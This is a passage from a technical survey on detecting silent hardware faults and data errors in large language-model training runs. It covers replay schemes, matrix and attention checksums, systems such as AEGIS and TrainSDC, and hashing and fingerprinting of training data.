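When one expert-parallel group spans the whole data-parallel dimension, splitting it in two gives each rank twice as many experts, and each expert receives tokens from half as many replicas. This changes the shapes of the matrix multiplications, so the library may run them with different kernels. The two halves still produce matching results on healthy hardware, but the replay no longer exactly repeats the computation that ran before the alarm, so a fault tied to a particular kernel may not recur.

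An operator could avoid this by keeping the original layout and running the batch twice in sequence on the whole cluster. Before the second run, every rank would move to a different server, so that no chip repeats its own work. This takes about as much time as running the batch on the two halves and needs no extra memory per GPU. But a defective chip takes part in both runs, so after a mismatch, at least two chips could be at fault. A third run with another arrangement could show which one is defective. This variant is inferred from the layouts, not from test results.

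Hybrid sharding fits replay best. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layout, which Meta's engineers use for jobs with about 100,000 GPUs. In each replica, thousands of GPUs divide the state and experts, and only the gradient all-reduce crosses between replicas. Meta chose this design to recover from crashes, but it would also let an operator split the replicas into two equal groups without changing the communication within any replica.

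### Faults that do not recur

A clean replay does not prove that the hardware is healthy. In the ten-run case from ByteDance, the third and fourth runs showed no loss spike although the cluster contained a defective GPU. If a fault appears independently in a share p of steps, the chance of seeing it at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives a 100-step replay a 63% chance of detecting the fault when it affects 1% of steps, about 10% when it affects 0.1%, and 1% when it affects 0.01%. In the last case, reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding such a fault with standard replay methods would use 2.9 times the computation of the entire training run.

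The rarest faults at ByteDance appeared in one of 100 million replays. These were probably replays of a short trace, since 100 million full training steps would take about three years at one second per step, while 100 million runs of a 10-microsecond kernel would take about 17 minutes. But the engineers can isolate such a trace only after the coarse comparison has identified a suspicious group, and a 100-step replay would usually miss a GPU that fails this rarely.

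In mixture-of-experts models, one fused kernel often does both the expert calculation and the communication, so SDCHunter can't hash the exchanged tensors. As a result, its coarse comparison can't use the expert-parallel groups to narrow the search. One faulty expert returns wrong outputs to ranks in several replicas, so a comparison by replica may flag all of them.

Engineers can sometimes trace damaged weights directly to the faulty machine. Salpekar and colleagues describe a model with two trillion parameters in which 32 consecutive parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer. The engineers looked up which server held that expert and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Because only one server held the expert, the corruption was harder to detect by comparison but easier to trace.

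Replay also fails if every run produces the same wrong result. In that case, SDCHunter falls back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's diagnostics. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one run is healthy. Replay can find several defective GPUs at once if their errors differ. Independent hardware faults are unlikely to produce identical errors, but a faulty kernel in the shared software easily could.

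Checking for errors before an alarm would require regular replays. Zheng and colleagues suggest computing hashes inside the communication kernels so that monitoring adds almost no overhead. Hashes alone would not be enough, because the hash of an activation has to be compared with another hash of the same activation. Always training both halves on the same data would halve the useful work. Repeating one step in 100 on other chips would add only about 1% more work, but would miss most errors that occur once. Meta's shadow machines, which repeat some of the live job's steps, are an example. Lei and colleagues also aim to detect errors during training, with a system that first flags possible corruption and then verifies it.

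### ByteRobust's two groupings

ByteDance has also used a replay method that needs less detail than SDCHunter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the method as part of ByteRobust, a system that handles many kinds of failure. When ordinary hardware tests, restarting and reverting to older code all fail to solve a problem, ByteRobust divides the machines into groups and replays the job on each group. It then divides them differently and repeats the test.

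For example, 24 machines can be numbered from 0 to 23. The first round groups every four consecutive machines, and the fault recurs in the group 12 to 15. The second round groups machines whose numbers have the same remainder after division by six, and the fault recurs in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough here, while repeatedly halving the suspects would take up to five.

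In general, z machines form n groups of m in each round. The answer is unique if m is no larger than n, because m consecutive numbers then all have different remainders after division by n. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, the groupings would flag 13, 14 and 20, even though 14 is healthy.

ByteRobust replays a job with its original tensor- and pipeline-parallel sizes but fewer replicas and layers. Removing layers also limits the memory problem described above, since a small group no longer has to hold the state of the whole model. However, it makes the replay less faithful. Zheng and colleagues avoid smaller test models because many of the defects they studied depended on the exact kernels and input values of the production job.

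Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs reached this replay. Most failures had simpler causes or went away after a restart. For incidents with NaN values, ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes, and at most two hours, to go from locating the fault to restarting.

ByteRobust first tries a less demanding test for NaN losses. Every machine runs one training step of a small reference model with the same weights and input, and the system compares the outputs bit for bit. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues use a similar tool that trains the same model deterministically on single servers and compares the resulting checkpoints. Because each server holds a whole model, neither test needs a second copy of the production job's shards. But neither tests the links between servers or uses the production model's data.

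A tool like this could still save a lot of time. In a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, an average of about five interruptions each. Some investigations took several days.

In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing two training runs bit by bit to find bugs as well as hardware faults. They point out that developers often compare only losses and gradient norms, where the effects of millions of operations can hide a small difference. ByteDance uses OpGuard together with SDCHunter.

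### Immediate replays at Google

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious metrics. The system compares checksums of each device's intermediate results to locate the error. On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and the team then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. The new system usually identified chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes.

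The team replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. The other 94% of replays were false alarms. Even if every replay took as long as the original step, the replays together would have added only about 0.25% to the computation.

Google replayed a step only if its metrics looked suspicious, so these rates would exclude corruption that had little effect on the metrics. The report also describes the faults as intermittent. If the second run uses the same chips in the same positions, a chip that makes the same mistake twice produces matching checksums, and finding it would require a run on other hardware.

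### Megatron's rerun state machine

Megatron Core has a feature that makes this distinction. According to NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, the training program passes a result, such as the loss, to a validation function. If the loss is NaN or unexpectedly large, the program restores the random state, rewinds the data to the start of the step and repeats the forward and backward passes on the same GPU. If the result is the same, the job saves a checkpoint, exits and restarts so that a different GPU can repeat the step.

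| Second run, same GPU | Later run, different GPU | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Different result | Not needed | Transient error |
| Same result | Different result | Persistent error |
| Same result | Same result | Correct result for that input |

If the restarted job puts the work back on the suspect GPU, the program detects this and does not count the rerun as an independent test. The checks run before the optimizer step, so a wrong gradient from the suspect step has not yet changed the weights.

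This method doesn't require bit-identical arithmetic. The repeated step must make the same sequence of validation calls, but the results can differ by a tolerance that the operator sets, such as 0.1%. This makes the method easier to use than SDCHunter but less sensitive. It compares only the values that the program submits for validation, and an error that barely changes the loss will not trigger a rerun.

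The program also cannot repeat steps before the current one. Suppose the optimizer writes a wrong weight at the end of step 99 and the loss spikes at step 100. Every healthy GPU that repeats step 100 starts from the same wrong weight and gets the same high loss. The program would then correctly report that step 100 ran without error but miss the fault in step 99. NVIDIA acknowledges this limit and plans to support reruns of several steps. SDCHunter avoids the problem if its checkpoint was saved before the first error, but in the injection test, an alarm based on the loss came 127 steps late on average.

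NVIDIA's *Resiliency* lists the feature as disabled by default in Megatron Bridge. When operators turn it on, it checks for NaN losses by default but not for loss spikes. NVIDIA still classes the feature as alpha software and advises operators to use the NaN check but not to rely on the full rerun procedure yet.

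## Can a device check its own arithmetic without a second copy?

A device can check most of its own arithmetic without a second copy. It can test a matrix product against an equation that every correct product satisfies, or repeat a calculation and compare the two results. Neither method needs another rank with the same weights, so both work on a tensor-parallel slice, a pipeline stage or an expert that exists only once. They can also catch an error in the forward or backward pass on the rank where it occurred, before the gradient all-reduce dilutes it and spreads it to every replica.

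### Checksums on matrix products

Suppose a layer multiplies two small matrices, written here row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  
B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]  
AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The chip can also get these sums without using AB. It adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those two numbers. The results are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. In general,

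(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. If the chip miscalculates the 50 as 58, the second row of AB adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the chip knows that this row is wrong.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) shows how a position-weighted checksum, like the one described for the all-reduce, can also find the column containing an error. In the example, the weighted sum of the second row should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but it is 43 + 2 × 58 = 159. The plain sum is off by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. Since 16/8 = 2, the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. This works only if the row contains a single error.

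Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications and additions, and the plain checksum adds less than 0.1% to that. The real slowdown is larger because the chip must also read the matrices and compare the sums. Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12% on Huawei's Ascend chips, while ByteDance's version, described below, takes 1% to 3% of training time.

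Under tensor parallelism, each rank can check its partial product before the ranks add their products together. In the earlier example, rank B contributed 3.5 instead of 3, and both ranks continued with the same wrong total. A checksum on B's product would have exposed the error before the addition.

The equation tests only the multiplication. If the 8 in B has already been corrupted to 9 when the layer starts, both calculations use the 9 and give 43 and 97. A wrong weight from a bad optimizer update therefore passes the check, and so does an activation damaged by an earlier operation. A checksum can find a damaged input only if the damage affects just one of the two calculations.

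### Why rounding hides errors

Like the checksum for the all-reduce, this one needs a tolerance for rounding. Suppose a row has 4,096 outputs between 1 and 2. Rounding them all to bfloat16 typically shifts their sum by about 0.14. If a fault changes one output by 0.1, which is at least 5% of its value, the shift in the sum looks like normal rounding.

The classical tolerance is proportional to K × u, where K is the number of products the chip adds for each output and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The theory behind it holds only when K × u is at most 0.01. Ma and colleagues calculate that for K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit precision (float32) but about 32 in bfloat16, the format most training uses, so the theory gives no valid tolerance for bfloat16.

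They therefore tested the checksum in float32, on every linear layer of an eight-layer model. It flagged errors frequently on only one of their fifteen faulty machines. This is weak evidence against checksums, because switching to float32 changed the tolerance and apparently also changed how the defects behaved. The machine with frequent alarms had made only one brief burst of errors in bfloat16. The tolerance also scaled with the norms of whole matrices, so a small error in one row could easily stay below it.

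*Calibrating the Checksum* sets the tolerance by measurement instead. Its author, Gautam Khosla, ran 20,000 correct bfloat16 products on one GPU, recorded about 80 million row differences and extrapolated a tolerance that a correct product should exceed once in a million times. He then flipped single bits in the outputs:

| Flipped bit | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% |
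| Lower half of the exponent | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper bits of the mantissa (the significant digits) | 5% |
| Lowest bits of the mantissa | 0% |

Longer sums did not make errors harder to find, although Khosla had expected them to. Comparing row by row did matter, since an earlier version of his check, which added all the rows into one number, missed every sign flip. Another version had a programming error that could occur in any such check. When a flip produced a difference that was not a finite number, the test for "greater than the tolerance" returned false, so the most obvious failures went uncounted until an audit found the mistake.

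Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance for each row from the mean, largest and smallest values in the matrices. They report finding every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 matrices, with no false alarms. The difference from Khosla's 83% shows how much the result depends on the test matrices and on how the injected flips change the values. For example, a flip that shrinks a small output to almost nothing barely changes the row's sum.

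Even one false alarm per million products would be too many for a large run if every alarm stopped training. If 10,000 GPUs each calculate 1,000 products per step, that rate gives ten false alarms per step. The program therefore needs to confirm an alarm before acting on it.

### Summing before the output is rounded

Modern accelerators avoid much of the rounding problem because they multiply bfloat16 numbers but sum the products in float32, rounding to bfloat16 only when they write the output to memory. A kernel can therefore sum each row while the values are still in the float32 accumulator. In the example with 4,096 outputs, the remaining rounding noise is far below 0.1, so the error is easy to detect.

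Gao and colleagues measured the largest relative difference between the two sums on healthy hardware. It was about 0.8% for bfloat16 outputs and 0.1% for outputs in FP16, another 16-bit format, but only about one part in a million before rounding. The input format hardly mattered. Products of 8-bit numbers had the same noise as FP16 products because both had FP16 outputs. The disadvantage of checking before rounding is that engineers must modify the matrix-multiplication kernel itself, since other programs can't read the accumulator.

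AEGIS, the ByteDance system that Lei and colleagues built, uses such a kernel. To measure the benefit, they recorded the usual float32 checksum difference for each operation during 500 healthy training steps. They then added errors of different sizes, relative to the median difference:

| Size of the error | Detected with bfloat16 outputs | Detected with float32 accumulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × median | 0% | 80% |
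| 1 × median | 0% | 98% |
| 10 × median | 19% | 100% |
| 100 × median | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 × median | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 × median | 100% | 100% |

The 80% in the first row is surprising because those errors are smaller than the usual rounding noise. AEGIS lowers its tolerance after a period without alarms, so it probably inspects some normal-looking products more closely and finds small errors among them. In production, checksums over bfloat16 outputs located no faults. All the faults that AEGIS confirmed by checksum were found with the float32 version.

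### A checksum for attention

Attention, which combines information from different tokens in a language model, satisfies its own equation. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The chip compares a token's query with the keys to get scores, and a function called softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

Let P be the matrix of attention weights, with one row per token, and let dO and dV be the gradients for the outputs and the values. The backward pass calculates dV = PᵀdO, which shares each output's gradient among the values according to the weights. Each row of P adds up to 1, so the total gradient doesn't change, and the column sums of dV must equal those of dO.

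For example, suppose there are two tokens with one number each. The first token's weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the second's are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output gradients are 4 and 12. The value gradients are then

0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 5  
0.5 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 11

Both pairs add up to 16. If the chip uses 0.5 instead of 0.75 for the last weight, the second gradient becomes 8, the total falls to 13 and the check fails.

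Lei and colleagues apply this to FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that saves memory by not storing the attention weights. In the forward pass it keeps one normalizing number per token, and in the backward pass it recalculates the scores and uses that number to turn them into weights. If the chip gets a score wrong in either pass, the scores no longer match the normalizing number, and the weights usually do not add up to 1. A single comparison that takes little compute therefore tests the score calculation in both passes and the product that gives dV.

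The check doesn't detect wrong weights that still add up to 1. If the second token's weights became 0.5 and 0.5, the value gradients would be 8 and 8, and the total would still be 16. This happens if the queries or keys are wrong before attention begins, or if the chip makes the same mistake in both passes. The equation also doesn't involve the weighted average in the forward pass or the gradients for the queries and keys, so those need other checks. Attention dropout would break the equation even on healthy hardware, because dropping weights changes their sum.

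### Using work that training already repeats

To save memory, large training runs often discard most activations after the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them, a technique called activation recomputation. With deterministic kernels, the two results must match to the last bit, so a program can check them by comparing their fingerprints. This check needs no tolerance for rounding error, and it works for operations that have no convenient equation to check the result against, such as layer norms and activation functions.

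AEGIS uses an XOR fingerprint, in which each bit shows whether an odd number of the values have a 1 in that bit position. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same bit position of different values cancel out. Xia and colleagues use a similar fingerprint in TrainSDC, their protection system, and add a second one that mixes in the position of each value, which makes this cancellation much less likely.

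AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations. Lei and colleagues argue that an error anywhere in the chain must change the last result, but rounding in a later operation can absorb a small error before it reaches that result. The backward pass may still use the slightly wrong intermediate value to calculate a weight gradient, although an error that small will usually do little harm.

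Recomputation covers only the forward pass, which is about a third of the matrix arithmetic. The backward pass calculates two gradients for each layer, normally only once. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) extends the method to all operations. It uses recomputation as the second run where training already does it, and repeats the other operations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In tests on up to 32 GPUs, this slowed training by 3% to 14%, and throughput was 12% to 35% higher than when everything was simply run twice.

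Like replay, a second run on the same chip misses a defect that produces the same wrong value each time. Lei and colleagues report that none of the faults they observed was deterministic. When they trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, the loss differed in only one run. The correct result of one matrix product was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but that GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

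But this evidence is partly circular. AEGIS confirms a fault only when two runs disagree, so a GPU that always made the same mistake would rarely appear among its confirmed cases. Such GPUs may well exist. Some of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed in every replay, although the wrong values may have varied.

A checksum on a matrix product can find an error that repeats every time, because the chip calculates the two sums it compares in different ways. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU's matrix circuits gave wrong results for inputs that the vector circuits in the same unit handled correctly. A checksum calculated on the vector circuits would fail to match such a product every time.

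### How AEGIS confirms an error

AEGIS combines these checks in two stages. The first runs during training and flags suspicious results:

1. For a matrix product, AEGIS compares the two checksums against a tolerance. It doubles the tolerance after an alarm and halves it after a quiet period, because normal rounding noise changes slowly as training proceeds.
2. If a difference is too large, it saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part. In the forward pass, this is the row of the input with the largest difference and the matching row of the output, since the weights stay in memory anyway.
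3. It puts the task in a queue and training continues.

In the second stage, while a pipeline stage waits for data from its neighbours, AEGIS repeats the saved calculation and compares the result with the original bit by bit. Normal rounding gives the same bits again, so false alarms disappear. AEGIS also reserves a short time at the end of each step for checks that did not fit into these waits. For recomputed activations, it only needs to compare the two fingerprints.

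The confirmation step loses the checksum's ability to catch errors that a GPU makes every time. If a GPU always makes the same mistake in a product, the checksum flags it, but repeating the product on that GPU gives the same wrong bits, so AEGIS classifies the mismatch as rounding. Repeating a small part on a different chip would avoid this but require some communication. The confirmation step also can't detect damage that an earlier operation did to a row before it was saved.

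AEGIS does not keep every error out of the model, because the gradients may already have gone through the all-reduce by the time it confirms a fault. It then reports the faulty GPU, and the operators remove it and resume training from an earlier checkpoint.

### AEGIS in production

In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN loss. At this rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. The rate per GPU-hour is nearly twice that implied by Meta's figures for Llama 3, which is consistent with those figures being lower bounds. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

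Comparing repeated computations detected 12 incidents, while checksums and the statistical warnings described below together detected six. ByteDance applied checksums to only a sample of operations, so these counts don't show that checksums are less useful. In tests without sampling on up to 1,024 GPUs, AEGIS slowed training by an average of 1.6% with row checksums. A fuller version that also covers the products for weight gradients slowed it by 2.4%. In production, the engineers chose a sampling rate that kept the slowdown to 0.86%. As with optimizer updates, sampling misses most errors that occur only once.

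Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had previously produced silent errors, training on each one ten times. AEGIS found all eight, though no single check did, while the vendor's diagnostic tests found two. The faults included errors in normalization, matrix products and attention, and a bit flip in GPU memory that the error-correcting code had not reported. The bit flip changed a float32 value between the forward and backward passes, so the recomputed result no longer matched.

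The comparison favours AEGIS in two ways. All eight machines had passed ByteDance's stress tests before they entered the training cluster, so the sample excluded faults that such tests find easily. AEGIS had also found the original fault on at least two of them. The result shows that AEGIS finds faults that diagnostics miss, but it does not estimate the share of all faulty GPUs that AEGIS would find.

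To look for missed faults, the team periodically replayed deterministic training tasks across the cluster and investigated unexpected crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main Transformer layers, where AEGIS had no checks. AEGIS also does not cover some stand-alone element-wise operations, which act on each number separately. Adam's update is one such operation, so protecting it requires the methods described earlier for errors after the all-reduce.

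The team observed no corruption caused by communication and suggests that error-correcting codes and link checks explain this. But AEGIS tests calculations and stored values, so a wrong sum in the all-reduce would not violate any of its equations. The replays and crash investigations could have revealed such an error, which somewhat strengthens the finding, but Adept's split checksums show that bad transfers do happen. The reduction checksum described earlier would test the all-reduce directly.

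AEGIS also found a software bug. The training framework had read invalid input data, which made a kernel write outside its assigned memory, and the recomputed result then differed from the original.

### Comparing ranks without expecting equality

AEGIS also compares replicas to look for errors that its sampling or tolerance would otherwise leave unconfirmed. At the end of each step, the ranks in a data-parallel group share their checksum differences for each operation. These differences vary even on healthy chips, because each rank processes different samples and rounds different numbers, but they should be of similar size. AEGIS takes the 90th percentile across the ranks and warns if one rank's difference exceeds it by a very large factor, for example a million.

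Suppose 64 ranks compute the same layer, and 63 of them have checksum differences of about 0.000002. If the last rank has a difference of 5, which is 2.5 million times larger, it is almost certainly faulty. A difference of 0.01 would not trigger a warning, even though it is 5,000 times larger than the others.

This comparison doesn't need a lasting second copy of any tensor. Under FSDP, the ranks hold different shards but gather the same weights and run the same operations on different data, so their checksum differences are comparable. The comparison does need enough ranks, because in a group of eight the 90th percentile depends on the largest value, and one faulty rank would raise the baseline used to detect it. If an expert runs on only one rank, there is no other rank to compare it with.

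AEGIS issued 21 such warnings in production. Engineers traced 11 of them to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU over a month, but diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault on it. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when activations can take unusual values. A warning is therefore a reason to test a GPU, but it doesn't prove that the GPU is defective.

### TrainSDC

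Xia and colleagues protect parts of the model differently because they found that errors in those parts have different effects. They injected faults into two small language models and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Errors in the values and feed-forward layers changed the loss a lot, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys had little effect at first but left the largest lasting change of any forward-pass errors. Softmax limits their immediate effect, so monitoring the loss or the size of later activations tends to miss them, but the model still learns from misallocated attention.

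TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice on the same GPU in every layer and compares fingerprints of the two results. The check covers the matrix products that create the queries and keys, any normalization, and the step that encodes each token's position.

For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much each block changes the overall size of the activations, and compares each rank's change with the median of the other ranks. Like the warnings in AEGIS, this is a statistical test on ranks with different data. TrainSDC sets the tolerance from recent healthy steps. If a rank triggers an alarm, the ranks discard their gradients and repeat the current step, before the optimizer has changed the weights.

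The monitor found large errors much more reliably than small ones. With 100,000 altered activations, it detected 85% of faults in a Llama model with one billion parameters and 67% in a smaller Qwen model. With ten altered activations, the rates were 35% and 15%. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

In the backward pass, TrainSDC reduces the damage from errors instead of detecting them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which scales all the gradients by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. In the earlier example, flipping one exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplied a gradient of 0.00001 by 65,536. After scaling, that gradient is about 0.33 and the same bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the value smaller.

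The scaling does not help every gradient. It turns a gradient of 0.01 into about 328, which changes four exponent bits from 1 to 0. Flipping one of those bits back to 1 multiplies the value by 256, and flipping another multiplies it by 65,536. Xia and colleagues choose the factor from the distribution of gradients in healthy steps, so the method works best when most gradients are very small and their distribution changes little.

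In the main test, six GPUs trained each model for 814 steps with 813 injected faults. When each fault altered 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, while training with all three protections ended within 0.0007 of the fault-free loss. When each fault altered ten values, scaling alone, which does not detect faults, removed about 95% or more of the final damage. All the injected faults were transient, and the program switched them off when it repeated a step, so the test provides little evidence about defects that return during the repeat.

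### MindSpore's checks on Ascend chips

MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, also checks for errors before gradients leave a device. Version 2.7.1 includes an older check that monitors the gradients of activations at normalization layers, according to its guide, *Feature Value Detection*. The check logs unusual values and, depending on the setting, also stops training. MindSpore reports a slowdown of less than 2% on Llama 2 7B.

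A newer method in MindSpore combines a monitor with a checksum. The monitor samples the gradients of the weights before communication, by default at an interval of 10, and flags values that exceed both absolute and relative limits. The default limits are high, at 1,000,000 and 100, so the monitor mainly detects very large errors. By default, MindSpore runs the checksum only after three anomalies within a set period. The checksum verifies matrix products on every device to find the faulty one.

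As in AEGIS, the check that needs less compute triggers the one that needs more. But AEGIS re-examines the calculation that caused the alarm, while MindSpore tests products that run later. The checksum can therefore identify the device whose error triggered the monitor only if that device makes another error during the later tests.

An example in the guide to version 2.10.0 shows another way the checksum can find no error. The program deliberately damages an activation on one of eight devices, and the monitor reports a weight gradient of about 5 × 10³⁰. About a minute later, the log shows a checksum result of 0, which apparently means that no matrix product failed the check. This fits the example, because the damage occurs between two layers and the next matrix product correctly multiplies a wrong input.

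The combined check works only in MindSpore's automatic and semi-automatic parallel modes, and its checksum covers only bfloat16 matrix products. Both the monitor and the checksum are off by default.

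## How can errors in data or code that all replicas share be found?

To find these errors, an operator has to compare the run with something that does not share them, such as a hash of the original data or a separately written training program. Comparing replicas does not reveal the errors because all replicas use the same dataset and code. Checksums on the arithmetic also miss them, because the chips compute the gradients correctly even when the text is wrong.

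Data-parallel replicas read different batches, but all the batches come from one corpus, prepared with the same tokenizer (the program that turns text into numbered tokens). One shuffle index, usually generated from a single random seed, assigns the samples to replicas. The ranks of a tensor-parallel group need identical batches, so one rank often reads the batch and broadcasts it to the others. In a replay, both runs process the same batch by design.

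A bad batch on one replica has the same effect as an arithmetic error in its local gradient. The all-reduce spreads the bad gradient to every replica, so their weights stay equal.

### Three data errors in a training step

In the first example, a storage fault flips one bit in a file of token IDs, changing token 1,000 to token 33,768. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the new ID is valid and the program raises no error. The rank that draws this sample looks up the wrong row of the embedding table and correctly computes a gradient for the wrong text. One such token among millions hardly matters, but a file tokenized with the wrong vocabulary would fill many batches with nonsense.

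A wrong shuffle index is harder to notice because every batch contains normal text. Suppose the loader should read six documents in the order 4, 1, 5, 0, 3, 2, but the index contains 4, 1, 5, 0, 1, 2. The model trains on document 1 twice and never on document 3. A job that restarts at the wrong position in the index also repeats or skips a stretch of data. The weights would match even if the ranks used different indexes, because the all-reduce gives every rank the same combined gradient.

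In the third example, rank A reads a batch for an eight-way tensor-parallel group, and a memory fault damages the batch before A broadcasts it. All eight ranks process the same damaged tokens, so their layer outputs and layer-norm weights agree. If the damage instead occurs on the way to one rank, that rank has different tokens from the other seven, and comparing batches within the group exposes the error.

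Pipeline parallelism allows a similar mismatch. The first stage needs the input tokens, and the last stage needs the labels, which are the tokens the model should predict. If the two stages load different samples, the model is trained to predict the tokens of one sample from those of another.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of training systems that found 26 parallelization bugs in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, a Microsoft framework that divides models automatically. One example is a data-loading bug in DeepSpeed that could slice a global batch wrongly and distribute it unevenly.

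Uneven slices can change how much each sample counts even though the replicas still agree. Suppose four ranks receive 3, 1, 2 and 2 samples instead of two each, and each rank averages over its own samples. The sample alone on its rank then has a weight of 1/4 in the gradient, and the three that share a rank have a weight of 1/12 each, when every sample should have a weight of 1/8.

### Hashing the corpus

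A manifest of file hashes, like the one for checkpoints, can reveal altered data. A Merkle tree combines these hashes into a single one, called the root. With four files F₁ to F₄ and a hash function H, the tree is:

h₁ = H(F₁), h₂ = H(F₂), h₃ = H(F₃), h₄ = H(F₄)  
h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If one bit of F₃ changes, h₃, h₃₄ and the root all change. An operator can compare the new tree with the old one from the top down. The roots differ, h₁₂ matches and h₃₄ does not, which narrows the search to F₃ and F₄.

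Someone who has only F₃ can check it against the root with two more hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, which form its Merkle path. For a million files, the path contains 20 hashes. The operator needs to sign only the root, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256.

Hashing even a very large corpus takes little time. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB, which 100 processor cores can hash in about ten minutes if each hashes 1 GB per second. But a check at the start of training misses files that change later. If the hash tree is built over small blocks instead of whole files, the loader can also check each block as it reads it.

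*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that tie a model to its dataset versions, their hashes and the sampling policy. *AIBoMGen* (2026) records hashes and signatures during training, but so far supports only classification and regression on tabular and image data. Common training pipelines don't necessarily record hashes. For example, MindSpore's *Comparing the Model Precision with that of Megatron-LM* explains how to convert text into a binary data file and an index file that both frameworks can load, but doesn't include hashing either file.

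As with checkpoints, the hashes reveal only changes made after hashing. If a preparation script drops the last paragraph of every document before hashing, the manifest contains hashes of the shortened documents and every later check passes. Hashing the output of each preparation stage helps, because an engineer can then rerun one stage and compare the results.

Checking the content can find errors that were there before the first hash. For example, an engineer can turn the token IDs back into text and compare it with the source, which would expose missing paragraphs or damaged tokens. The comparison would miss a wrong vocabulary if the same one were used to encode and decode the text, so the engineer should also compare the vocabulary file with the one the model is supposed to use.

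### Checking the order and the batches

File hashes do not show which samples the loader delivered. To check the order, the operator can sign the seed and a hash of the shuffle index along with the Merkle root. A second program can then rebuild the index from the seed and compare its hash with the signed one. This finds a damaged index, but if both programs use the same faulty shuffling code, they produce the same wrong order.

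A separate test can check that every document appears as often as planned. In the example with six documents, the numbers in the correct index add up to 15 and those in the faulty one to 13. Some errors would leave this sum unchanged, so a real test should count how often each document appears. This count would not detect a missing shuffle, since an unshuffled list also contains every document once.

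Batch fingerprints are hashes used to check what data reaches the model. Each rank can hash its token IDs just before the embedding lookup, after any broadcast, and log the result with the step number. The hash should also include the labels and the mask that sets which tokens count towards the loss. At four bytes per token, a global batch of four million tokens takes up 16 MB, so hashing it adds very little work.

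Fingerprints must match within a tensor-parallel group. They should normally differ across data-parallel replicas, where a match suggests that two replicas have read the same samples.

The most thorough check uses a separate reader that tokenizes the source text, applies the signed order and hashes the resulting batch. An operator can then compare this hash with the one in the training log. The table shows what each check would find, assuming the signed order is correct.

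| Error | Weights match across replicas? | File hashes | Document count | Fingerprints within tensor-parallel group | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File altered after hashing | Yes | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Index repeats a document | Yes | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Batch damaged before broadcast | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Batch damaged on the way to one rank | Yes | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
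| Text wrongly tokenized before hashing | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found if its tokenizer is right |

As with optimizer updates, checking a random sample would miss most isolated errors. But the reader doesn't need accelerators, so an operator could check every batch. If one core tokenizes a million tokens per second, four cores can keep up with a run that processes four million tokens per second.

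An independent check of the data should not use the training job's loader or tokenizer library, since a bug there would affect both sides of the comparison. For the same reason, Megatron's rerun feature does not independently check the data when it repeats a step with the same loader.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for traces of the training data in the weights, whereas a batch log records what the ranks read. Their tests are meant to let an outside auditor confirm a developer's claims about the training data, but an operator could also use them to look for accidental errors.

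In their scheme, the developer derives the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), s_rand)

Here d₁ to d_a are the data points, and s_rand is a number the developer chooses so that several runs can use the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of a document therefore produces an unrelated order. An auditor who has the hashes can calculate the correct order.

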